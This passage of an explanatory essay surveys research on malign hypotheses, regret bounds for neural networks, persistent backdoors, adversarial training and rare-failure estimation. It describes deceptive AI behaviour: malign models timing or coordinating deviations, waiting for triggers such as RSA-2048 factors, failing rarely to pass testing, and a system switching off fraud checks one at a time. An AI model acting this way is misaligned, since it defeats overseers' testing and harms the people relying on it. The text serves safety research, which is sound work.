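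Christiano had tried something similar but found a problem with giant universes that perform every possible computation. Such a universe is very simple to describe, and a hypothesis could use the free allowance in its bridge rules to pick out any of those computations. Kosoy replied that the allowance isn't free when used this way, because picking out a program of n bits requires a particular machine with roughly n states. If a random machine has m states, with m much larger than n, the chance that it contains the right one is about m⁻ⁿ. For n = 100 and m = 1,000, that is 10⁻³⁰⁰, whereas writing the same program directly into the physics has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

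This answers that objection, but Christiano remained scared of any attempt to write down the right prior. He expected any mistake to leave a gap that an attacker could exploit. The learner might also fail to account for facts that the simulated agents had discovered by reasoning. He preferred to aim for a learner that reasons at least as well as any attackers inside its hypotheses, so that it would notice whatever they noticed. Kosoy was more optimistic. She argued that attackers who evolve in a universe favoured by a biased prior will probably share the bias, so they will attack learners in universes like their own. Most biases would then raise or lower ε and δ together and leave their ratio much the same.

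Even a moderate ratio might also require much more computation. Christiano suspected that efficient learning algorithms run one hypothesis most of the time, so running enough of them to apply Kosoy's rule could multiply the computation for each decision by ε/δ. At a ratio of 1,000, the company would have to compute 1,000 predictions to get one. Kosoy hoped that an efficient algorithm could consider several plausible hypotheses without running them all, since a malign hypothesis already reasons about two hypotheses, itself and the world it is attacking. Christiano answered that a malign hypothesis only has to consider a short list of hypotheses, while a learner has to search widely enough to find the true one.

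### Would malign hypotheses take turns?

One query to the clerk eliminates 1,000 malign models if they all deviate on the same request, but she has to answer 1,000 queries if each deviates on a different one. The ratio ε/δ therefore determines the worst-case number of queries, and the actual number depends on when the models deviate.

Cohen expected many deviations to fall at the same moments, because some moments are much better for deviating than others and malign models with different goals would tend to pick the same ones. Their false predictions would differ, but one answer from the clerk would contradict them all. Spreading the deviations out would wear down the humans and might help a later model succeed. Cohen compared this to a public good, because a model that deviated early to help later ones would lose its influence and never benefit.

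Christiano thought competent models would spread out for selfish reasons. If enough of them picked the same moment to make the learner 99.99% likely to notice and ask, any less crowded moment would be a better choice. Cohen suggested that competition can destroy everyone's gains, as when rival firms cut prices until nobody makes a profit. Christiano answered that those firms have nowhere else to sell, and that if they could choose among more countries than there are firms, they wouldn't all enter the most attractive one.

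Christiano then estimated the damage. Suppose the learner's operators will tolerate only a billion queries, and a billion competent malign models each look for one good opportunity to do damage. The operators must lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity is worth. Otherwise, one of the models has made a mistake, because it could have picked a better opportunity that the learner left unchecked. Because the learner decides at random whether to ask, Christiano adjusted the argument to use two billion models and two billion opportunities. At least one of those opportunities has at most a 50% chance of causing a query, so the expected loss is at least half of what the two-billionth-best opportunity is worth. He admitted that the argument was not fully formal.

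Suppose the payments company's clerk will answer 1,000 queries and there are 2,000 malign models. If the 2,000th-largest payment is £10,000, Christiano's argument gives an expected loss of at least £5,000. If 2,000 different payments could each bankrupt the company, the chance of bankruptcy is at least even. But if only five could, the clerk might check those five herself, and the argument would guarantee only the smaller loss. The expected harm therefore depends on how many decisions are dangerous as well as on how many models are malign.

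Cohen argued that the learner doesn't have to guess which moments to check, because a deviation by any model with enough weight triggers the query. If α is low enough to keep an honest model in the top set, and will stay that low, a malign model achieves nothing by deviating openly. It can only make small shifts between actions that the clerk might take anyway, or wait in case the operators raise α after a billion queries. In the meantime other models would have to use up those queries, and Cohen saw no reason why any of them would.

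Christiano and Cohen make different assumptions about how long the human is available. Christiano's learner has a fixed number of queries and loses something important when they run out. Cohen's learner can keep asking, and he cared about the long-run share of decisions that need a query, not the total number of queries. He didn't mind if malign models delayed their deviations, as long as each deviation still led to a query. This is a good reply if the clerk is always available. If she isn't, the company has to let the learner act without asking her in some cases where its models disagree, and Christiano's argument applies again.

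Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, asked why malign models shouldn't coordinate. They might all imitate the true model perfectly until it dropped out of the top set, then deviate together, which could be arbitrarily bad. Cohen replied that the models can't influence one another and each gets only one chance. A model that didn't cooperate would benefit from the others' waiting as much as they did. He compared the models that wait to people who let fruit on public trees ripen while others eat it early. Hubinger answered that some models would cooperate regardless of what decision theory recommends, and that these models should eventually prevail. Cohen thought specifying such a disposition would take extra bits, which would lower those models' prior weight.

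Perfect imitation also can't push the true model out of the top set. As with Steady and Switch, it leaves the posterior odds unchanged, so a true model that starts with enough weight relative to its imitators will still have enough later. If α is too high, the true model may be missing from the top set almost from the start, and then the malign models don't need to coordinate for long.

Another participant suggested that the models might help one another because their goals partly overlap. A malign model might prefer a near-certain takeover by another malign model to a 0.1% chance of its own takeover and a 99.9% chance that the humans end the experiment. Cohen thought this was possible but uncommon. A malign model would probably value a world shaped by another malign model almost as little as one shaped by humans, so it would have little reason to sacrifice itself.

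## Do neural networks obey a similar error bound?

Kosoy's rule and Cohen's imitator both need a list of weighted hypotheses, which a neural network doesn't have. The √T bound on regret doesn't cover networks either, because their losses aren't convex. Christiano admits that it's usually impossible to prove much of interest about SGD on neural networks, but he expects something like the bound to hold.

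### Why Christiano expects a similar bound

The proof relies on the fact that, when losses are convex, the point SGD has reached is always the best one for a slightly modified objective, which combines the losses so far with a penalty for complicated or distant solutions. A neural network's losses are not convex, so SGD can settle in a local minimum that is much worse than the best point, and no theorem limits how much worse.

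Christiano calls this a hiccough. SGD's failures hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so he would compare the system with the best model SGD can find, which he calls the best learnable model. He considers the argument for a regret bound against that model heuristic but apparently valid. He also expects any alignment method to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find. With both the bound and that explanation, engineers would have most of what they need to argue that SGD's regret against the aligned model is small.

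The last point helps only once somebody has that explanation. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the system with the best learnable model and so is useful only if the network stays able to learn. Suppose the phone company's assistant has been trained so many times that SGD can no longer teach it new tariffs. Its regret against the best model that SGD could still reach is then close to zero, even though it keeps telling customers about tariffs that no longer exist.

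Whether neural networks obey a similar error bound is an empirical question. Christiano wrote in 2021 that he would change his view if experiments showed online bounds to be a problem, but that the experiments he knew of broadly matched the theory.

### One model instead of many

Hubinger raised a different difficulty in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Cohen had suggested that if perfect Bayesian learners are safe and neural networks are not, greater intelligence might solve the problem. Hubinger answered that solving it this way would require a less efficient training process, not a more intelligent model. He expects engineers with any given amount of computing power to get more out of SGD, which improves one model step by step, than out of a method that compares a large population of models. He thinks SGD behaves roughly like a MAP learner.

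In the payments example, each fraudulent approval shifted weight from the malign hypothesis to a true one already in the mixture. A network that holds a single model has no true hypothesis to shift weight to. When the auditors report a fraud, SGD changes the parameters so that the same error becomes less likely. The result might be an honest model, or the same malign model, now better at predicting what auditors catch. The odds formula gave the malign hypothesis a budget of five deviations, but nobody has a formula that gives the number for a network.

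Kosoy saw no sharp divide between SGD and Bayesian learning. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate a Bayesian one, in the sense that it needs a reasonable number of examples relative to some sufficiently broad prior. She conceded that proving this for a particular algorithm and then turning it into a safety guarantee would take real work. Hubinger agreed that SGD must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but doubted that error bounds would follow. Cohen suggested building on a different type of network, the Gated Linear Network, which has proven error bounds. Hubinger was not convinced that this would help.

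If SGD finds only one model at a time, engineers could run it several times. Kosoy proposed starting each run from different random parameters, treating the resulting networks as a rough list of the most probable models, and asking a human when they disagree. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same basic way tend to behave alike, and that their differences seem to shrink as the networks get larger. If they all make the same mistake on an input, they won't disagree, so the human won't be asked.

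In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, the researcher Abram Demski considers how much computing it would take to train many networks and act only when they agree. Using 100 networks takes about 100 times as much as using one. Demski estimates that a high chance of including a safe model would require about ten networks if the training method produced a safe one 10% of the time, and about 10,000 if it did so 0.01% of the time. At the 10% rate, ten independent attempts actually give a 65% chance, and it takes 44 to reach 99%.

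But Demski expects the attempts to be almost entirely correlated. Suppose "10%" means a 10% chance that the method always produces safe models and a 90% chance that it never does. Then the chance of getting at least one safe network is 10%, whether you train one network or ten thousand.

Cohen thought the comparison was unfair because a true MAP learner must evaluate many hypotheses to find the best one, so storing the runners-up would take little extra work. Demski answered that SGD has no runners-up to store. Engineers could save earlier versions of the network from the same training run, but these would resemble the final version, perform worse, and probably contain the beginnings of any malign structure in the final version.

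Demski also doubted that a benign model would stay on the list. Suppose a learner is imitating Sally, and the one benign model left happens to predict her opinions about flowers correctly, while a malign one correctly predicts her opinions about butter. If Sally then becomes preoccupied with butter, the benign model loses so much weight that it drops off the list. Cohen replied that being right about butter has nothing to do with being malign, so there should also be a benign model that is right about it. That reply is convincing for a learner that checks every reasonable model. But Cohen conceded that a more efficient search might never generate that benign model, and this concern applies to SGD, which is a very efficient search.

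Cohen hoped that any search good enough to reach general intelligence has to generate diverse hypotheses, so one large network might already contain many. Demski asked how anyone would check whether these hypotheses agree. Cohen had no method, but argued that his theory had at least reduced the problem to extracting diverse models from a network, which other researchers could work on. Demski said that people he knew had spent far more than ten hours on this kind of algorithm and concluded that it led nowhere.

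Demski's main worry would remain even with a good list. A malign model can force a query by disagreeing, so it can control when the learner asks for help, and a query at the wrong moment might do harm. Cohen pointed out that a malign model can do this only once, because its false prediction then eliminates it. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits, and he did not believe that any 20-bit message could end the world.

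### Could one network learn when to ask?

Kosoy had another proposal, which doesn't need a list of models. Engineers would train a single network in a huge number of artificial worlds, where mistakes do no damage and the correct probabilities are known. The network could either make a prediction or ask for help. Asking would earn 0, and a prediction would earn:

```
1 − (1 − a) × the largest value, over all outcomes, of (p + b) / (q + b)
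```

Here p is the network's probability for an outcome, q is the true probability, and a and b are small numbers, say 0.1 and 0.01. A perfect prediction then earns 0.1, slightly more than asking. If the clerk would certainly block a request and the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to approval, it earns about −81. A network that maximizes this reward therefore predicts only when it has good reason to be confident. Kosoy said the details were probably not quite right.

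Hubinger objected that nothing guarantees SGD will find a network that tries to earn this reward. It might find one that behaves well only during training. Kosoy answered that engineers could measure how the network performs. If it ran without failure in n artificial worlds, its chance of failing in another would be about 1/n.

That works for a network that fails at random, but not for one that waits for a sign that training is over. Hubinger thought any model useful in the real world would find such a sign, because text from the internet reveals things like the current year. Kosoy replied that a network trained only in artificial worlds could not tell the real world from those, provided the real world resembles another draw from the same source. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty lies in this assumption, but seriously questioned whether it could hold in practice. He also expected networks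 trained on real data to be far more capable, which would give developers a strong reason not to use Kosoy's method.

### Do networks keep adapting after repeated changes?

Christiano's low-stakes argument works only if a network can adapt to each change in its inputs, no matter how many changes came before. The convex proof guarantees this because the new best point is always within a limited distance of the learner, even if past training has left the learner in a bad position.

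Standard neural networks trained on a long sequence of tasks can become worse at learning new ones, as Dohare and colleagues (2021, 2024) and several other groups have found. This is called loss of plasticity. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) distinguishes it from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it knew about old tasks. According to the paper, early tasks drive the parameters into a restricted region that later training has trouble escaping, and the same steps that improve performance on the current task contribute to this.

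Even a slight loss of plasticity can greatly increase the total number of errors. Suppose the phone company replaces its tariffs 50 times, and its assistant gives bad advice in 500 conversations before it adapts to the first replacement. If every replacement takes equally long, the total is 25,000 conversations with bad advice. If each takes 5% longer than the one before, the total is about 105,000, including about 5,500 after the fiftieth replacement. A regret bound that allows a fixed amount of regret for each change would fail.

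Part of the problem seems fixable. A network's parameters tend to grow during training, so a step of a given size changes the network less. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links loss of plasticity to this decline in the effective learning rate, and finds that raising the rate again can restore many of the conditions that helped the network learn early in training.

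Most plasticity experiments switch abruptly from one task to the next. In tests on four benchmarks, *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks kept their plasticity for longer when the tasks changed gradually. This is encouraging for a company whose customers' questions drift over the years, but less helpful to Christiano's argument, which relies on a guarantee that also covers sudden changes.

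The most encouraging evidence comes from *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), which studies models fine-tuned (trained further) on one task after another. Later tasks became mildly harder to fit, but the loss of plasticity (the ability to learn new tasks) "remains limited". The paper measures plasticity by adding up the model's loss while it learns a new task, which is close to what a regret bound limits. If a fresh model accumulates a loss of 100 and a model already fine-tuned on many tasks accumulates 125, the second has retained 100/125, or 80%, of its plasticity.

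However, the researchers also restarted the learning-rate schedule at every change of task, which resembles the remedy just described. Their result therefore supports carefully managed retraining more than it supports running SGD for years with the same settings. This is a small limitation, because engineers can restart the schedule of a commercial system too. If that fails, they can go back to an earlier copy of the network and train it on all the data collected since, though this requires more computing and may increase latency.

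Networks keep adapting after repeated changes, but sometimes more slowly each time. Christiano's expectation therefore needs a modest revision. A √T bound is doubtful for plain SGD on an arbitrary sequence of tasks, but more plausible if training includes some way to maintain the network's ability to adapt.

### Does training remove a behaviour that it never meets?

A network can adapt well to every input it receives and still contain a rare failure. Researchers study such failures by planting a backdoor, a behaviour the network shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), for example, one backdoor makes a language model answer in French when the prompt contains a certain sequence of three random words, and another makes it write in capitals.

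Suppose engineers fine-tune the French-speaking model on a million ordinary English prompts, none of which contains the three words. The model correctly answers all of them in English. Its French answers never appear, so they add nothing to the loss, and no step of SGD is aimed at removing them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that models with a backdoor showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.06% of their responses to prompts without the trigger, so ordinary training would rarely elicit it.

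For the same reason, training couldn't separate Steady from Switch. But a network differs from a list of hypotheses because the same parameters produce both its ordinary and its triggered behaviour. Training on English prompts changes those parameters and may accidentally damage the French answers, much as a network can forget an old task while learning a new one. So there is no theoretical reason to expect the backdoor to disappear, but also no guarantee that it will survive.

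Experimental results are mixed. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted deceptive backdoors in language models and then applied the standard safety techniques, including training on good examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the backdoors persisted through every technique. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) more cautiously describes the same results as showing that some such behaviours can persist.

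The cautious description fits the later evidence better. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* examines what happens to backdoors in language models that use software tools when someone fine-tunes the models again. Some backdoors disappeared, some survived in part, some persisted, and some were rerouted. Fine-tuning a model on clean data might remove a backdoor, but an engineer can't infer that it has from the model's good behaviour on that data.

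These experiments show that training can fail to remove such a behaviour, but they don't measure how often training produces one by itself. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that if safety training fails when researchers know about the deception and are trying to remove it, it is even less likely to remove deception that arose unnoticed. That may be right, but researchers train these backdoors into models deliberately, and a behaviour that arose by chance might be easier to remove.

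None of this contradicts a regret bound, because regret counts only the decisions that come up, and a trigger that never appears causes no loss. If a customer of the phone company types the three words, the assistant answers in French, the customer complains, and the engineers add the conversation to the training data. They may need several such complaints before the behaviour stops, because one example might teach the network only a narrow exception. In a low-stakes setting, the engineers can wait for more complaints. If the same three words made the payments company's system empty its accounts, the system could have almost no regret until a request contained those words.

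## Can catastrophic failures be trained away in advance?

The payments company wants to find the request that empties its accounts before a fraudster sends it. Under Christiano's 2016 model of catastrophes, the company would mainly need somebody who can recognise a catastrophe when shown one.

### Practising on invented cases

In this model, an AI system works through a series of episodes, each of which might be a single payment request. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the system observed and did. An oracle, perhaps a human analyst, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic, including transcripts of made-up situations. Engineers can therefore invent a forged invoice, record the system's response and show the oracle the result before the system handles any money.

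During a real episode there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript means the system has failed. Christiano therefore judges a system by its probability of catastrophic failure and by the total reward it earns if no catastrophe happens. He compares that reward with the reward of the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if it meets two conditions:

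- The system made a catastrophically bad decision.
- Its observations were plausible, so the engineers have a right to expect it to cope with them.

The first condition isn't met if thieves break into the company's bank while the system is approving a £20 invoice. The second probably isn't met if an invented request comes with forged confirmations from every bank in the world.

Christiano also assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript in any environment. A reader objected in the comments that this is a fairly strong assumption. If the environment can do anything computable and the oracle evaluates only outcomes, some environment produces the disaster regardless of what the system does, so no policy is safe. Another reader replied that Christiano's oracle evaluates actions as well as outcomes, and flags only bad decisions. The first reader answered that the system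 would then learn to avoid only the catastrophes it could have foreseen, and that Christiano hadn't explained how the oracle would identify those.

The restriction seems reasonable, because a system that had to prevent every possible disaster would have little time left for its ordinary work. But it makes the oracle's job harder, because the analyst may have to judge what a more capable system should have foreseen.

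### Hardening a learner

If engineers could consult the oracle as often as they liked, they could "harden" any online learner before each real episode:

1. Run the learner in every possible environment and show the oracle the transcripts.
2. If one is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. If none is, start the real episode.

This process ends because a competent learner makes only a limited number of mistakes. According to Christiano, the number of catastrophes found is at most the time it takes to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real episodes. The earlier majority vote among 2²⁰ hypotheses made at most 20 mistakes. Similarly, if the vote is among 2²⁰ payment policies, at least one of which never approves a ruinous payment, the learner stops approving ruinous payments after at most 20 simulated bankruptcies.

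Hardening uses up the limited number of deviations a malign hypothesis can make in the same way. If the malign hypothesis in the payments example makes its five deviations on invented requests, the oracle's verdicts lower its odds just as the auditors' reports would, and the company loses nothing. Some of the environments in the search also contain triggers that never appear in ordinary training.

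Nobody could carry out the search. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible requests of 100 characters, each a letter or a space, and every extra character multiplies that number by 27.

Christiano's substitute is a game between the learner and an adversary, a second AI system that plays the environment. The adversary wins if the transcript is catastrophic. Each catastrophic transcript is added to the learner's training data with reward −1 and to the adversary's with reward +1. When the adversary loses, it gets reward −1, so it learns to attack better. The real episode starts only after the adversary has lost a chosen number of games in a row.

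Training away catastrophic failures in advance is a form of adversarial training. Christiano hoped that if a good adversary couldn't cause a catastrophe, real situations couldn't either. He saw serious problems with the method and didn't expect it to work on its own, though he thought engineers could combine it with others. A malign hypothesis uses up its limited errors in simulation only if the adversary finds a case where it would deviate and the hypothesis can't distinguish that case from a real one.

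### A test with fan fiction

Christiano proposed the project that became the first direct test of this approach. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and it fails if the fourth introduces a physical injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, scores each proposed sentence for injury, and the system keeps proposing sentences until one scores below a strict threshold.

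The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets of fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote stories by hand while watching the classifier's score. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased their examples. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score.

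| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training doubled the work needed to find a failure, and the failures that contractors still found seemed milder. One story that fooled the original classifier revealed that a character had only one hand left. The worst of ten stories that fooled the final classifier implied that somebody's father had already died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures, including direct injuries.

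The table shows no improvement on ordinary stories, though two or three misses are too few to detect a small improvement. The low miss rate came largely from the strict threshold, which did little harm because a story can continue in many ways. A payments company, by contrast, couldn't reject a quarter of its genuine invoices, and a fraudster would willingly spend 26 minutes to empty its accounts. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for much higher reliability.

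Wu and Hilton (2024) report in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that training a model against one method of searching for failures generally gives weak protection against other methods. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial training could teach a backdoored model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which hid the bad behaviour without removing it.

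### A trigger that no tester can fake

Some triggers, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, are out of reach of any practical adversary. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger cited it when he objected that adversarial training doesn't work on deceptive models.

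A malign model could behave well until it sees the two prime factors of a number that nobody can yet factor. It can check them with one multiplication, and if they are right, it can infer that the world has changed a great deal and that training is probably over. Christiano's exhaustive search would expose what the model does next, because one of its environments contains the primes, but an adversary that replaces the search would have to factor the number to find them.

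In his interview with Filan, Ziegler described two ways a deceptive model could get past its testers. It could wait for a striking change in its circumstances before failing, as in the RSA-2048 case. If it couldn't tell testing from use, it could instead fail at random, so rarely that it would probably pass testing but fail at some point in a much longer period of use.

Kosoy's test in n artificial worlds covers random failures without an adversary, provided each run lasts as long as the engineers intend to use the system. She argued that the chance of catastrophe has to be very low but doesn't have to be zero. If the real run is one more draw from the same source, n clean runs leave a risk of about 1/n. This is because if exactly one of the n + 1 runs fails, it is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is the real one is 1 in n + 1.

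Kosoy conceded that this would require a prohibitive amount of simulation, although the amount doesn't grow exponentially. To reduce the risk to one in a million for a system that will run for a year, the engineers would need to simulate a million years.

Hubinger pointed out that the test doesn't cover conditional failures. If the real world contains the factors of RSA-2048 and none of the simulated worlds does, a million clean runs provide no evidence about what the model will do when it sees those factors. He thought a useful model would also find other clues, such as how closely people were checking it and whether other models had begun to misbehave.

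Kosoy's remedy, training only in artificial worlds, would hide such clues. She argued that it could also produce capable systems. A malign model that deliberately makes a false prediction must contain the knowledge that the prediction is false. A training process powerful enough to find that model should also be able to find one that uses the same knowledge to abstain.

Hubinger replied that the deceptive model may be much easier to find, because it can have a very simple goal and work out that it should behave well during training, whereas an honest model needs the whole intended goal built in. Kosoy answered that her intended goal, the reward for confident and accurate predictions, isn't complicated. The remaining question was whether engineers can keep a competitive model from telling when training ends. Hubinger thought this was probably impossible.

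For models trained on internet text, Hubinger seems to be right. Researchers at Anthropic still regard the problem as open. Their *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes a model that could carry out extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory, and raises the question of what would make developers comfortable deploying it widely.

### Can engineers measure random failures more cheaply?

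Kosoy's method counts failures, so it needs about a million runs to detect a one-in-a-million risk. Statisticians have long used a method called importance sampling, which can need far fewer. Suppose one request in a million contains a phrase that makes the payments system fail. Testers draw requests from a source where half contain the phrase, so about half the tests fail. Because the phrase is 500,000 times as common in this source as in real use, they count each failure as 1/500,000 of a failure. After perhaps a few dozen tests, the average comes out at about one in a million.

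The same method works for failures that depend on chance inside the model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt might produce 99,999 refusals and one harmful answer. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use the way safety training changed a model's word probabilities to make failures more common, then work back to the original rate. For versions of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, they could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labelled outputs and an unlabelled scan that takes little compute, while counting failures directly can take hundreds of thousands of outputs.

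Importance sampling can give very unstable estimates if the original model sometimes fails in a way that the substitute source almost never does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which draws its samples from a progressively less aligned copy of the model, calls this under-coverage. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model. They use its internal representations to keep shifting the sampling towards half-finished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

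Developers also need to know how the risk grows when millions of people send different prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a team mostly from Anthropic, measure each prompt's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to rise predictably as the set grows. With invented figures, a forecast might look like this:

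| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (10⁻²·⁷) | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (10⁻¹·⁸) | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The actual method estimates this factor from the ten riskiest test prompts. Jones and his colleagues tried it on prompts that ask for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method did so 72% of the time.

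These methods make Kosoy's kind of evidence much easier to gather, but the failure rates they can measure are high for a catastrophe. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means ten failures a day. Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same source as the test prompts. If a model fails only when it is given the factors of RSA-2048, every test prompt has an elicitation probability close to zero, so the forecast failure rate is close to zero too.

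### Estimating a failure that nobody can find

A conditional failure may be easier to estimate than to find. Filan takes an example from Ziegler's paper that uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random. If the payments system misbehaved whenever the function's output for a request started with 80 zero bits, testers would need about 10²⁴ attempts to find such a request. But somebody who understood the rule could calculate the probability, 1 in 2⁸⁰, without finding one.

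Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, tried to make such estimates for small language models. They asked how often each model, given random text, would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true frequencies. They picked tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so few that simple counting would almost always give zero.

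Two of the methods used importance sampling, which requires finding inputs that produce the token. The other two used activation extrapolation, which records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates from their pattern how often activations would fall in the region that produces the token. The better of these two splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different recordings as if they were independent, so 65,536 recordings give about 4.3 billion combinations.

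Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and both approaches did better than counting. However, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that these estimates were adjusted using the true frequencies, which nobody would know in practice. Without the adjustment, recombination tends to give estimates that are too high, while importance sampling often gives exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which is the more dangerous mistake for a payments company.

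Parulekar and Liu propose a third method, which also works on activations but approaches the rare event in stages. For example, it could break a one-in-a-million event into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Its estimates are less biased but vary more from token to token. Recombination can still do better on measures that heavily penalise underestimates.

Wu and Hilton are interested in activation extrapolation, despite its weaker results, because engineers could train a model to reduce the estimate. This might remove failures that nobody has found, whereas doing the same with importance sampling would amount to adversarial training, since that estimate comes from known failures. To catch a deceptive model, they suggest drawing test inputs from a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could meet in use.

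For RSA-2048, such a source could include random numbers of the right length, each with a probability of roughly 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being a correct prime. Researchers have tested activation extrapolation on probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, in models with at most four layers and for single-token failures.

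## Do the two halves together cover every failure?

Solving both halves would produce an AI system that performs well on average and never makes a catastrophic decision. Christiano's 2018 plan, which Alex Zhu described with Christiano's endorsement in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), aimed at roughly these two guarantees. In the comments, a critic doubted that the two together would be enough for either good performance or safety.

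### Scores that don't add up

The critic treats an AI's behaviour as a long list of probabilities, one for each action it might take on each observation. Engineers who train for average performance and separately penalise catastrophes are in effect maximising this:

```
average of f(o, a)  −  largest value of c(o, π(o)) over all o
```

Here o is an observation, a is an action, and π(o) is the list of probabilities for the AI's possible actions on o. The function f scores single actions, and c measures how catastrophic the AI's behaviour on o is. The first term is linear, so each decision adds its own score regardless of what the AI does elsewhere. However, people's preferences about the AI's behaviour are often not linear.

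Say the payments company exchanges pounds for dollars. One copy of its system handles the pounds and another handles the dollars, and the company loses money if only one copy goes ahead.

| Pounds | Dollars | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | £0 |
| block | block | £0 |
| approve | block | £100 |
| block | approve | £100 |

Scoring each choice separately can't reproduce the real totals. The first two rows contain each of the four choices once, and so do the last two, so both pairs of rows would get the same total score, but the real totals are £0 and £200. A ban on catastrophes doesn't help much either, because neither approving nor blocking is catastrophic in itself.

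Engineers could avoid this problem by always rewarding approval, so that the two copies match. The critic claimed only that nobody had given a good argument that suitable scores are always easy to find, not that they never exist. Some of the critic's other cases are harder. If several copies have to go to different places, a fixed preference for one place is exactly wrong. In programming, a single wrong character can crash the whole program. If an AI gets each character right 99.9% of the time, a program of 1,000 characters has about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. At 99%, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, although the average score has barely changed. Once the program contains one fatal error, a second does no further damage, so how much each character matters depends on the ones before it.

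Scoring whole programs instead of characters would fix that case. But the critic expected the same problem to recur at a larger scale, because people can only judge fairly short pieces of work, and the value of each piece also depends on how it fits with the others.

### What Christiano said in reply

Christiano suggested scoring each decision by its marginal impact, the difference it makes given everything else. He admitted that this can leave a system stuck. In his example, a system must get three things right to win a prize and currently gets none right, so getting just one right doesn't increase its score.

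Suppose a £30,000 contract requires three correct documents. If the system gets each document right 10% of the time, the other two will both be right 1% of the time, so a correct first document is worth £300. If it gets each right 90% of the time, a correct first document is worth £24,300. Christiano would leave this valuation to the overseer, the human or AI system that gives the scores. The overseer can score the first document by what it will be worth once the system is trained, rather than by what it is worth now.

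His 2021 formal definition does something similar, because `U[t]` measures the value of each decision assuming the AI is aligned from then on. The losses then add up exactly, even when the underlying utility isn't linear. In the currency exchange, the whole £100 loss is assigned to whichever copy decides second. This answers much of the critic's objection in principle, but it requires an evaluator who understands how each decision interacts with all the others.

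The critic suspected that training on feedback can't teach the relevant long-term reasoning, even with a great deal of work on the rewards. Evolution eventually produced animals that plan ahead, but their plans don't simply follow what evolution selected for. Christiano replied that every decision-maker faces such difficulties, so the useful comparison is with an unaligned AI that might outcompete an aligned one. He thought his approach could keep up if the overseer had access to the knowledge the unaligned AI would use to plan.

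He also said that the ban on catastrophes was meant to stop a few decisions from mattering vastly more than the rest, not to repair the linear approximation. If one payment in a million matters a million times as much as an ordinary one, it counts for as much as all the others together, and a learner may not see one until it has seen a million examples. He saw making an AI predictable enough for its copies to coordinate as a separate problem, much like making it good at chess.

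That last reply is fair if the question is whether an AI is trying to do the right thing. It is less reassuring to someone asking whether the AI will do damage, since two well-meaning copies can still lose the company £100.

### Ten harmless changes

An AI system can also combine small deviations on purpose. Suppose ten independent checks guard the company's main account, and any one of them would stop a fraudster from emptying it. The system can switch off a check that raises too many false alarms. Switching one off costs the company about £1,000 in minor fraud, as long as another is still running. Once all ten are off, the company loses £50 million.

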